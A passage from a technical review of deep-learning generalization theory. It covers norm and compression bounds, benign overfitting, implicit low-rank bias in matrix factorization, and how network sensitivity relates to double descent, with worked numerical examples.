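Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) extended this approach to deep networks. *Position* describes their result as a bound relating test error to margins and a Lipschitz-like quantity. The main term is the product of spectral norms, so a network with a small product and large margins would be insensitive and accurate on new data. In practice the product is usually too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

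Dziugaite and colleagues report that Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found some of the best bounds of this kind grow as the training set grows, although the actual error shrinks. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no improvement to the norm can help. Their proof concerns uniform convergence, the method behind most such bounds, which guarantees that training and test error are close for every function in a set at once.

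A simplified version of their argument uses 100 training examples. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1), and a million random noise coordinates whose squares add up to 200. One step of gradient descent from zero points w along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If we set w equal to that sum, the classifier behaves as follows:

- On a new example, the informative coordinate contributes 100 to the correct side and the noise typically shifts the score by about 2, so the classifier is almost never wrong.
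- On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy in w, which raises the score to about 300.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, that match subtracts 200, the scores fall to about −100, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong.

The reversed training set is just as probable as the original. A uniform guarantee has to cover both, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100%, even if it applies only to the classifiers that gradient descent produces.

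Norms may also be a by-product of training and not a cause of generalization. Doubling the weight vector w in a linear classifier changes no predictions, but it weakens any guarantee that depends on the length of w. *Position* gives an example in which changing the optimizer or its learning rate greatly changed the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on pictures of clothing, but barely changed its test error. The path norm combines the products of weights along every path from input to output. For small training sets, it was around 10⁵ with stochastic gradient descent and around 0.1 with Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to between 10⁵ and 10⁶.

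### Controlled comparisons of the proposed measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on the same networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They tried three values for each of seven settings, including width, depth, batch size and optimizer, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run at the same low training loss so that differences in fit could not explain the results.

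The table shows how well five of the measures ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by generalization gap. A score of 1 means the measure put them in the right order, and −1 means exactly the reverse order. For comparison, the true gap with a little random noise added scored 0.714 across all the networks.

| Measure | Only depth varies | Only width varies | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.175 |
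| Bound from spectral norms | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.537 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.263 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.373 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 |

Parameter count ranked the networks in the wrong direction, since deeper and wider ones tended to have smaller gaps. The bound from spectral norms did even worse. The product of norms is a poor estimate of sensitivity in deep networks, so the bound's failure doesn't show that low sensitivity is unimportant.

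Sharpness did best, despite the rescaling objection. The version in the table changes each weight in proportion to its size, which removes the problem in the one-unit network. Raising both a and b by 1% increases ab by about 2%, whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 0.02 and 300.

Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averages like these hide failures. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The networks in each pair differed in one setting, and they used each measure to predict which network had the smaller generalization error. Every measure was always wrong for at least one change of setting. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. The two studies used different settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout.

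A measure that fails this demanding test can still be useful in a narrower range of cases. Most of the 24 measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, and norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in error larger than the random variation between runs.

### Benign overfitting

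A model can fit random errors in its training labels exactly and still predict well on new data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) studied when this happens in linear regression, and called it benign overfitting. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that their answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread across directions and on the choice of the minimum-norm solution. If X is a matrix with one row per training input, and y is the vector of labels, the minimum-norm interpolator is

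w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This is the solution that gradient descent from zero reaches, as in the earlier example with two weights.

A numerical example shows how the errors become harmless. Suppose we have 100 training examples. Each input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which determines the correct label. It also has 10,000 weak features, each randomly equal to 0.01 or −0.01, which are unrelated to the correct label. Every training label contains a random error of typical size e.

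To fit one label exactly, the model must shift its prediction at that input by about e. The squares of the weak features add up to 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so changing each weak feature's weight by 0.01e, with the sign that feature has at that input, produces this shift. At a new input, only about half the signs match, so the 10,000 contributions of ±0.0001e mostly cancel and the prediction shifts by about 0.01e. The shifts from fitting all 100 label errors add randomly to about 0.1e, so fitting them through the weak features adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared test error.

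This requires many weak features relative to the number of examples. With only four, each equal to ±0.5, a single label error would shift new predictions by about 0.5e. The weak features must also have little total variance. If each of the 10,000 were ±0.1, their squares would add up to 100, and the minimum-norm solution would fit half of the true signal through them and lose that half on new inputs.

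Fitting the noise has a much larger effect on worst-case sensitivity. Each of the 100 weight changes has length e, and they are nearly at right angles to one another, so their sum has length about 10e. If the strong feature's true weight is 1 and e is 1, the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to about 10. The test error stays low because typical inputs hardly vary in the direction of that sum. But moving an input by 0.1 in exactly that direction changes the output by about 1. Overfitting can therefore be harmless on average and still make a model vulnerable to deliberate changes to its input.

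It is less clear how much this explains about deep networks. In linear regression the features are fixed, so we can check in advance whether the weak directions can absorb noise. A deep network learns its features, and training could create or remove such directions. Wilson shows that the phenomenon also occurs outside neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older type of statistical model, can fit every training label in CIFAR-10 even when some have been altered, and its accuracy on new images falls gradually as more labels are altered.

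### Short descriptions and soft preferences

Wilson argues that theories of generalization should focus on which functions a model is biased toward, and that the number of functions it can represent matters much less. Suppose we fit data with a polynomial of very high degree and add a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x, such as the sum of γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1. The polynomial can still fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a straight line, the fit will be close to a straight line. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalized one and with a quadratic. The penalized one did at least as well as the others on three kinds of data and at every sample size.

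A decades-old bound makes the argument precise. For a single function chosen before seeing the data, the probability that test error exceeds training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. Now assign each function h a weight P(h), also before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. If we allow each function a failure probability of P(h)·δ, the total is at most δ. Solving e^(−2nt²) = P(h)·δ for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

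test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number of functions does not appear in the bound. If a code describes h in C bits, we can set P(h) to 2^(−C), so a short description gives a strong guarantee.

The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has 1,649,402 parameters, which take about 53 million bits to store at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound then adds about 19 to the training error, which is useless because error can't exceed 1. If the same function could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, the bound would add only 0.24. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed this far. Given the images, it can reproduce the labels, so its description is almost certainly at least as long as theirs, or about 166,000 bits. The bound then adds about 1.07, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

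PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution over weights, with a penalty that depends on its distance from a distribution chosen in advance. A flat minimum allows a broad distribution with low training loss, which reduces the penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes how Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound (one better than guessing) in 2017 by searching for the distribution that minimized it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave guarantees for compressed ImageNet classifiers but called them far from tight. It estimated that, for a sharp bound, a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would need to be compressed to about 30 KiB, roughly a tenth of the size then achievable. The formula above would give 36% in that case. Wilson reports that by 2022 a compression bound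 had guaranteed a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters.

*Position* disputes that tight bounds of this kind explain generalization. In its tests, compression caused a large training error, which grew with the size of the training set and tracked the compressed network's test error, while the complexity term barely changed. Much of the bound's accuracy therefore came from mistakes that the original network did not make. Another PAC-Bayes measure, computed from the weights, gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these datasets differ greatly in difficulty. A measure based on the probability that random weights fit the training set ranked the datasets correctly, but it leaves out everything that training adds.

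A short description does not limit how sensitive a network can be. The zigzag network with 61 parameters, for example, is easy to describe but has a slope of 1,024 almost everywhere. Compression can explain why a large network generalizes, but explaining why it is smooth requires another assumption, such as that the rules for labeling natural images are simple and smooth.

### Bounds for language models

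*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds for language models by treating each training document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that this leaves relatively few examples, so the bounds required severe compression and applied only to models that wrote poor text. The 2024 paper instead counts tokens (words or parts of words) as examples and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

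Non-vacuous bounds can still be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtained a bound of 13.60 bits on the loss of Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Random guessing would give 17.97 bits, and the measured loss was 6.43.

Newer methods compress the training process instead of the final weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count the bits needed to encode the training labels one block at a time, each with a network trained on the earlier blocks. They then subtract the bits the fully trained network would need to encode the same labels. The difference estimates how much information training put into the weights, and its correlation with the generalization error exceeded 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers had already used this subtraction as a rule of thumb, and Yang and colleagues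 proved that, for networks that nearly interpolate, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) obtained much shorter codes for language models in *Requential Coding*. In their method, a student model generates possible training samples, and a stronger teacher, usually trained on real data, selects the one that the student trains on. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the student's samples, so the code only needs to record the teacher's selections. These take few bits when the two models already agree. The code's length therefore depends on how much the student still has to learn from the teacher, and not directly on the student's parameter count.

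For models with billions of parameters, this gave tighter guarantees than the previous best method, which rounds the weights to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding causes no errors. The bounds also became tighter as models and their training data grew together. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with equal loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes. This is strong evidence against using parameter count as a measure of complexity, though the guarantee covers the student, which only approximates the teacher. Wilson also notes that many language models are not overparameterized, so their success is less puzzling than that of an image classifier that could memorize its training set. Wilson considers it an open question why larger models favor more compressible solutions.

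## From 2017: how depth steers training toward low-rank solutions

Adding a layer to a ReLU network changes both the functions it can represent and the path that training takes, so experiments on depth usually mix the two effects. Removing the ReLUs separates them, because N linear layers multiply their input by W_N × … × W₁, which is a single matrix W. If the hidden layers are wide enough, extra layers add parameters without changing which functions the network can represent. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues trained a product of two matrices on problems with many exact solutions. Gradient descent tended to find unusually simple ones, although the loss contained no penalty and the factorization could represent every solution. Later researchers found that the tendency is stronger with three or more factors.

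### Rank, singular values and matrix completion

A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, their sum is the nuclear norm, and the number that are not zero is the rank. A matrix with singular values 10 and 0.01 has rank 2, although its second direction hardly matters, so researchers often use the effective rank instead. To compute it, we divide the singular values by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting proportions, and exponentiate. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while 10 and 0.01 give about 1.01.

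The standard test problem is matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix from some of its entries. The known entries are the training set, and the error on the others is the test error. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 5 depends on 975 independent numbers. A few thousand known entries can therefore be enough to recover the rest, if the method favors low-rank solutions.

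If we run gradient descent on the entries of W directly, the missing entries keep their starting values, because the loss does not depend on them and their gradients are zero. If we instead write W = W₂W₁, with two 100 × 100 factors, there are 20,000 parameters and W can still be any 100 × 100 matrix. But each missing entry is now a row of W₂ times a column of W₁, and the same row and column also help determine known entries, so fitting the known entries changes the missing ones.

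### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues studied symmetric 50 × 50 matrices with no negative eigenvalues, written as UUᵀ. In one experiment, they tried to recover a rank-2 matrix from 300 random weighted sums of its entries, fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of this size. With small steps and a starting point close to zero, gradient descent recovered the matrix well even when U was a full 50 × 50 matrix. The solution's nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the sums exactly. Larger steps or larger starting weights led to other solutions.

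"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectured that, as the step size and the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient descent converges to the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This would have been convenient, because minimizing the nuclear norm was already a well-understood way to recover low-rank matrices.

"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their order does not affect their product. The case of a single measurement shows why small starting weights favor low-rank solutions. If UUᵀ starts as α times the identity, its component along an eigenvector of the measurement matrix with eigenvalue a grows as α·e^(2sa), where s depends on how long training has run. Suppose two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9. When the first component reaches 1, the second has reached 0.25 if α = 10⁻⁶, but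 only 0.01 if α = 10⁻²⁰. The proof does not cover most matrix completion problems, because measurements of single entries generally do not commute.

### Why large singular values grow first

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) added more factors in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using products of two, three and four full-size matrices. Every depth worked well when many entries were observed, but with few entries, three or four factors gave much lower errors than two. In these cases, the solutions had a lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and the difference was larger for the deeper products.

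The existing theory could not explain this, because Arora and colleagues also proved that Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem about commuting measurements holds at every depth. Arora and colleagues therefore studied how the singular values of W change during training.

The main idea already appears with numbers in place of matrices. Let σ be the product of N equal positive numbers, so that each factor is σ^(1/N). By the chain rule, the gradient for one factor is the derivative of the loss ℓ′(σ) times the product of the other N − 1 factors, which is σ^(1−1/N). Changing that factor then changes the product by σ^(1−1/N) times as much. Adding up the contributions of all N factors gives

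dσ/dt = −N · σ^(2−2/N) · ℓ′(σ).

The result for matrices requires two assumptions. Training must follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the factors must start out balanced, meaning that

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ

for each pair of neighbors. Balance makes neighboring factors share their singular values and line up their directions, so each factor has singular values σ^(1/N). Gradient flow preserves this balance, and small random starting weights satisfy it approximately. Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value of W then follows the equation above, with ℓ′(σ) replaced by the slope of the loss in the direction of that component. We can call the negative of this slope the pull on the component.

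A singular value of 1 grows as fast as one of 0.01 under equal pull when N = 1. It grows 100 times as fast when N = 2, and about 464 times as fast when N = 3. Small differences in pull therefore turn into large differences in size. The last column of the table shows this for two singular values that both start at 0.001, where the pull on the first is always twice the pull on the second. It gives the size of the second when the first reaches 1.

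| Factors (N) | Speed at σ = 1 relative to σ = 0.01 | Second singular value when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 464 | 0.006 |

With three factors, the second singular value in this example cannot exceed 0.008, however large the first one grows. The ratio of the pulls stays fixed when there is only one measurement. With more measurements, the pull on the first component fades once it has fitted its share of the data, and the remaining error can make the next component grow. If the first few components fit all the known entries, almost no pull remains on the others, and they stay close to zero.

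In experiments by Arora and colleagues, singular values barely moved at first and then grew quickly, and the change was more abrupt with more factors. They saw this on random matrices and on 10,000 known ratings from a 943-by-1,682 table of film ratings. In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020), Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues analyzed ordinary gradient descent in a simplified estimation problem and identified periods of training in which the effective rank is close to that of a low-rank approximation of the true matrix. Their experiments suggest that the effective rank rises during training, so the solution starts simple and becomes more complex only as needed to fit the data.

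Depth and small starting weights can partly substitute for each other. Shrinking the starting weights lowered the rank further with two factors but had no visible effect with three or four. Arora and colleagues thought that two factors might match three, but only from starting weights far smaller than those in common use. Depth can lower the rank only when the network has more than one output, because with one output W is a single row and its rank is at most 1. Earlier work on linear classifiers with one output had found that gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin solution at any depth.

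The theory covers fewer cases than its frequent use as an explanation suggests. *Compressive Sensing* suggests by analogy with a simpler problem that general matrix recovery has a low-rank bias, and supports this with experiments on 20 × 20 matrices. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) points out that the work on low-rank bias considers gradient descent or gradient flow, not the optimizers people use in practice. The choice of optimizer could matter. Rotating the hidden layer of W₂W₁ changes neither W nor the loss, and plain gradient descent gives the same W after such a rotation. Adam may not, because it scales the step for each weight separately. Partly because the theory is so limited, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to estimate implicit regularization directly from training in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*.

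### Why no norm describes the preference

Two counterexamples in 2020 showed that the conjecture is false in general. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, two equal to 1 and four equal to 100. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights instead reaches a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that related recovery guarantees still hold under stricter assumptions about the measurements.

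This example leaves open whether gradient descent minimizes some other norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled that out with a 2 × 2 matrix. Three of its entries are known, and the fourth is x:

W = [x, 1; 1, 0].

For any x, the two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 both equal 1. At x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01, so the effective rank is close to 1. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is at its maximum of 2. Making x larger lowers the effective rank but increases all three norms.

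The growth law determines what gradient flow does here. With two or more factors, the speed of a singular value falls to zero along with its size, so it never crosses zero, and the determinant of W keeps its sign throughout training. Under common random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half. In that case

x·w₂₂ > w₁₂·w₂₁

at all times, where w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂ are the network's current values for the known entries. Training moves the right-hand side toward 1 and w₂₂ toward 0. When w₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, x must be at least about 100, and as the loss approaches zero, x grows without limit.

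A norm penalty would have the opposite effect, because for any norm, the exact solutions that come close to minimizing it have x within some bounded interval. The same three entries therefore rule out every norm as an explanation for x going to infinity. The example does not require an exact zero. If the last entry is 0.1 instead, a positive determinant keeps x at 10 or more when the fit is exact, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.1.

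The theorem assumes that training drives the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this only for two factors that start from a multiple of the identity, but their experiments showed the same growth in x at other depths and with ordinary random weights. They proposed viewing the implicit regularization as minimizing rank. That fits both counterexamples but is not a complete description either. Gradient flow minimizes rank at best locally, and Arora and colleagues cite a proof that, with three or more factors, the path of W cannot exactly match gradient descent on the loss plus any penalty.

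### Low rank in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear function has no single matrix whose rank we can measure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews reports of low rank in Jacobians, in weight matrices, in the features a network computes, and in Gram matrices, which record how similar those features are for each pair of inputs. A network can have low rank in one of these senses and high rank in another.

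In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), Huh, Mobahi and colleagues measured the effective rank of networks' Gram matrices. With random weights, deeper networks had a lower effective rank, with or without ReLU, and the difference remained after training with gradient descent. In linear networks, it also appeared with Adam, L-BFGS, an evolutionary algorithm, and even when they kept the best of 100,000 random draws. They concluded that much of the bias comes from the architecture, because in deeper networks a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank features. Guess and Check experiments, which draw random weights until a draw fits the data, test that idea more directly.

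Starting weights alone do not explain these results. When Huh and colleagues gave shallow linear networks starting weights with the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network, the shallow ones still ended up with higher rank. But the deepest networks in this experiment did not fit the training data completely, so part of their low rank may reflect a failure to learn. Deep ReLU networks also had trouble fitting high-rank linear functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly. The effect at initialization also depends on the architecture. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites work in which rescaling each unit's values using the current batch (batch normalization) prevented the collapse in rank.

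Huh and colleagues then tested whether the bias improves image classifiers. They replaced each layer of a small convolutional network with a product of several linear layers, which adds parameters during training but doesn't enable the network to represent any new functions. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.2% with two layers in place of one and to 63.5% with four, but eight gave only 61.5%. Penalizing the nuclear norm gave 58.1%, and penalizing the effective rank gave 57.2%. On ImageNet, the gain from doubling the layers shrank from 1.8 percentage points for the 8-layer AlexNet to 0.4 for an 18-layer ResNet, and a 34-layer ResNet did worse. A preference for low rank seems to help only until the network is too simple for the task.

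Proofs for ReLU networks give mixed results. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and two outputs, trained on two examples. If the angle between the examples is more than 90 degrees, an exact solution exists whose first weight matrix has rank 1. They proved that gradient flow from small weights never converges to such a solution when the two correct outputs point in different directions. In their experiment, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and all 79 had rank 2. Two linear factors with the same dimensions do tend toward low rank, so adding the ReLU changes the outcome.

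For deep networks, Timor and colleagues proved a result in the other direction about the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a network of depth 3 fits the data with a Frobenius norm of at most 4 in each layer. Then in the smallest-weight solution at depth 30, the ratio of a layer's spectral norm to its Frobenius norm is on average at least 87%, and at depth 300 it is at least 98%. This ratio is 100% only for a matrix of rank 1, and is 32% for a matrix with ten equal singular values. The proof adds single-unit layers to the shallow network, which spreads the amplification over many layers so that each can have a norm close to 1.

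This theorem has two limits. The network has a single output, so the later layers need to pass on only one number, which makes low rank there less surprising than it would be with many outputs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the smallest weights, but gradient flow on the squared error is not known to do so without weight decay. On a classification loss, gradient flow is known only to approach a stationary point of the corresponding problem, which need not be the best solution.

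Several newer results also rely on weight decay, so they are partly about explicit regularization. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that weight matrices had lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori, in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, found a low-rank bias at the stationary points of training with weight decay, without needing to analyze the training path. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proved that skip connections do not remove the low-rank bias. In very deep linear residual networks with weight decay, this bias lies between minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank.

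*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why training deeper networks leads to lower-rank solutions. If five matrices each have a Frobenius norm of 1 and r equal singular values that line up with those of their neighbors, the norm of their product is 1/r². That is about 0.063 for r = 4 and 0.004 for r = 15. The rank-4 network can therefore produce scores about 14 times as large with the same total weight, and larger scores reduce the classification loss. The paper found that rank fell as depth increased, even though the low-rank solutions had smaller margins between classes relative to the size of the scores.

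### Why low rank does not imply low sensitivity

Suppose the Jacobian of one network has singular values (5, 0, 0) at some input, and that of another has (3, 3, 3). Their Frobenius norms are 5 and about 5.2, so random noise in the input changes the two outputs by almost the same amount. But a change in the worst direction is multiplied by 5 in the first network, whose Jacobian has rank 1, and by only 3 in the second, whose Jacobian has rank 3. The network with the lower rank is therefore more sensitive in the worst case. Low rank limits the number of independent input directions that affect the output, but the effect along those directions can still be large.

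Training can produce a solution with low effective rank and a large Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is its largest singular value, which in Razin and Cohen's example grows to infinity as the effective rank falls toward 1. The smallest-norm solution, x = 0, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Weight decay in a deep network can also favor steep functions. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, cites a formula for the smallest sum of squared weights with which L linear layers can represent a matrix. This minimum is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the matrix's singular values σ. With one layer, it is similar for singular values of (5, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3), at 25 and 27. With ten layers, it is 1.38 and 3.74 per layer, and even for (500, 0, 0) it is only 3.47. If matrices with singular values (500, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3) both fit the data, weight decay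 on ten layers therefore favors the first, which can amplify a small change in the input 500 times, over the second, which at most triples it.

Jacot extended the analysis to nonlinear networks using two notions of rank. The Jacobian rank is the highest rank of the function's Jacobian at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which we can compute the function by reducing the input to k numbers and then calculating the output from those. As depth grows, the smallest sum of squared weights per layer needed to represent the function approaches a value between the two ranks. This happens because extra layers only have to copy the k numbers forward, and the squared weights of a layer that copies k numbers sum to k.

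In a nonlinear network, this preference can favor a rank that is too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line, as in Zhang and colleagues' construction for memorizing arbitrary labels. Jacot proved that such a fit must become steeper as the number of training points grows. For example, if the inputs are 10,000 random points in a unit square and the correct output is the input itself, the true function has rank 2 and a slope of 1 in every direction. The outputs of a rank-1 function lie along a single curve, and a curve through all 10,000 points is at least about 70 units long. No two inputs are more than 1.42 apart, so the slope must reach about 50 somewhere.

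Whether weight decay favors the steep function depends on depth. Copying both coordinates adds 2 per layer to the sum of squared weights. For a function with a slope of 50, Jacot's lower bound on this sum is 50^(2/L) per layer, which is 2.19 for 10 layers but only 1.48 for 20. The true function therefore has the smaller sum at depth 10, but at depth 20 the bound no longer excludes a rank-1 fit with a smaller one. More data increase the depth at which this happens, and for any fixed dataset the solution with the smallest sum has a rank close to 1 once the network is deep enough.

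Gradient descent did not find these steep solutions in Jacot's experiments, even in very deep networks. The middle layers of a 13-layer network trained on a rank-4 function had a rank of about 4. Jacot suggests that training stops at other local minima, perhaps because very steep functions correspond to sharp minima, but the result supporting this explanation covers only shallow networks with one-dimensional inputs.

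When a deep network recovers the right rank, it can become less sensitive. Jacot considers an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, on data that lie on a k-dimensional surface. If the network's bottleneck rank is also k, it projects inputs near the data onto that surface, which removes any noise that pushed them off it. In the experiments, deep autoencoders removed this noise without being trained to, and shallow ones did not. Depth can therefore lower sensitivity in some directions and raise it in others, and we can only tell which effect is larger by measuring trained networks.

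## From 2019: how sensitivity changes with width and with depth

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described and named double descent, a pattern that joins the classical account of overfitting to the behavior of very large models. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical theory predicts, but after peaking near the interpolation threshold it falls again. Wilson notes that their paper showed this in random forests and random feature models as well as in neural networks with one hidden layer, and that the effect had been reported about three decades earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) found it in modern deep networks as they increased the width. Because the Jacobian norm had tracked the generalization gap in Novak and colleagues' experiments, researchers next asked whether sensitivity peaks at the same model size as test error.

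### How a peak can arise

A small linear model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is always 1, but the second of two training labels is wrongly given as 1.5. The model uses one, two or three features, and gradient descent starts from zero weights.

| Features | First input | Second input | Weights after training | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (1) | (1.25) | 1.25 |
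| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 5) | 5.10 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0.1, −1) | (1.25, 0.07, −0.25) | 1.27 |

With one weight, the model cannot fit both labels and predicts the value halfway between them. With two weights, only one solution fits, and it must map inputs that differ by 0.1 to outputs that differ by 0.5. With three, infinitely many solutions fit, and gradient descent finds the one with the shortest weight vector. The length of that vector is the Lipschitz constant of a linear model, so sensitivity peaks at the interpolation threshold, here two weights.

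Past the threshold, adding a feature can never lengthen the shortest exact solution, because the old solution still works if the new feature has a weight of zero. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because they learn their features and training need not find the smallest weights. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proved that the test error of multilayer networks falls, rises and falls again as width increases if training penalizes the path norm. Yu attributes the rise to shrinkage caused by the penalty, and does not claim that this explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty.

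The peak also depends on how we measure size. In the table, the models with one and three weights have almost the same norm, although only one of them fits the data. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study test error as a function of the weight norm. They note that models of the same size can have completely different test-error curves, some without a second descent.

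### Sensitivity peaks where test error peaks

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels changed at random. They scaled the width of every convolutional layer by a multiplier from 1 to 64 and kept the depth fixed. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks had 510 to 1,556,106 parameters and the ResNets had 2,902 to 11,168,266. None of the networks used weight decay, batch normalization or other explicit regularization.

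At each training image, they computed the largest factor by which the Jacobian of the raw scores can stretch a small input change, then took the root mean square over all images. They call the result the empirical Lipschitz constant, although it is an average over data points.

This average rose until the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as did the test error, for every architecture, dataset and noise level they tried. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, with 20% noisy labels, the threshold came at a multiplier of 14 (about 76,000 parameters) for the convolutional networks and 5 (about 69,000 parameters) for the ResNets. Beyond it, sensitivity fell while the parameter count grew another 20-fold in the convolutional networks and 160-fold in the ResNets.

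Confidence cannot explain the peak. Gamba and colleagues measured the scores before the softmax and found that confidence changed steadily with size, without a peak at the threshold. The peak in sensitivity also appeared on test images, and even on images of random noise.

During training, networks near the threshold needed many passes through the data to fit the last examples, and their sensitivity kept climbing as they did so. Much wider networks fitted all the data quickly, and their sensitivity then rose only slowly. In most layers, the weights also moved farthest from their starting values, relative to the size of those values, near the threshold. Gamba and colleagues conclude that a wide network stays smooth because it can fit the data without moving far from its smooth starting point. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the researchers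 did not vary the distance while holding width fixed.

Gamba and colleagues found the same peak in vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and in eight-layer translation transformers. The translation result is weaker evidence about the function itself because they measured the gradient of the loss, which also depends on confidence. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because common practices such as early stopping remove it. Gamba and colleagues trained their translation transformers on 200,000 sentences without dropout or weight decay, conditions that make a peak more likely.

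### How weight gradients limit input gradients

To explain the peak, Gamba and colleagues proved that

(m² / ‖W₁‖²) × average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ average of ‖∇_θf‖².

Both averages are over the training set. On the left, ∇ₓf is the Jacobian with respect to the input, m is the length of the shortest training input, and ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer's weight matrix. On the right, ∇_θf is the Jacobian with respect to all the weights. If small changes to the weights barely affect the output, small changes to the input also barely affect it, unless ‖W₁‖ is large or m is very small.

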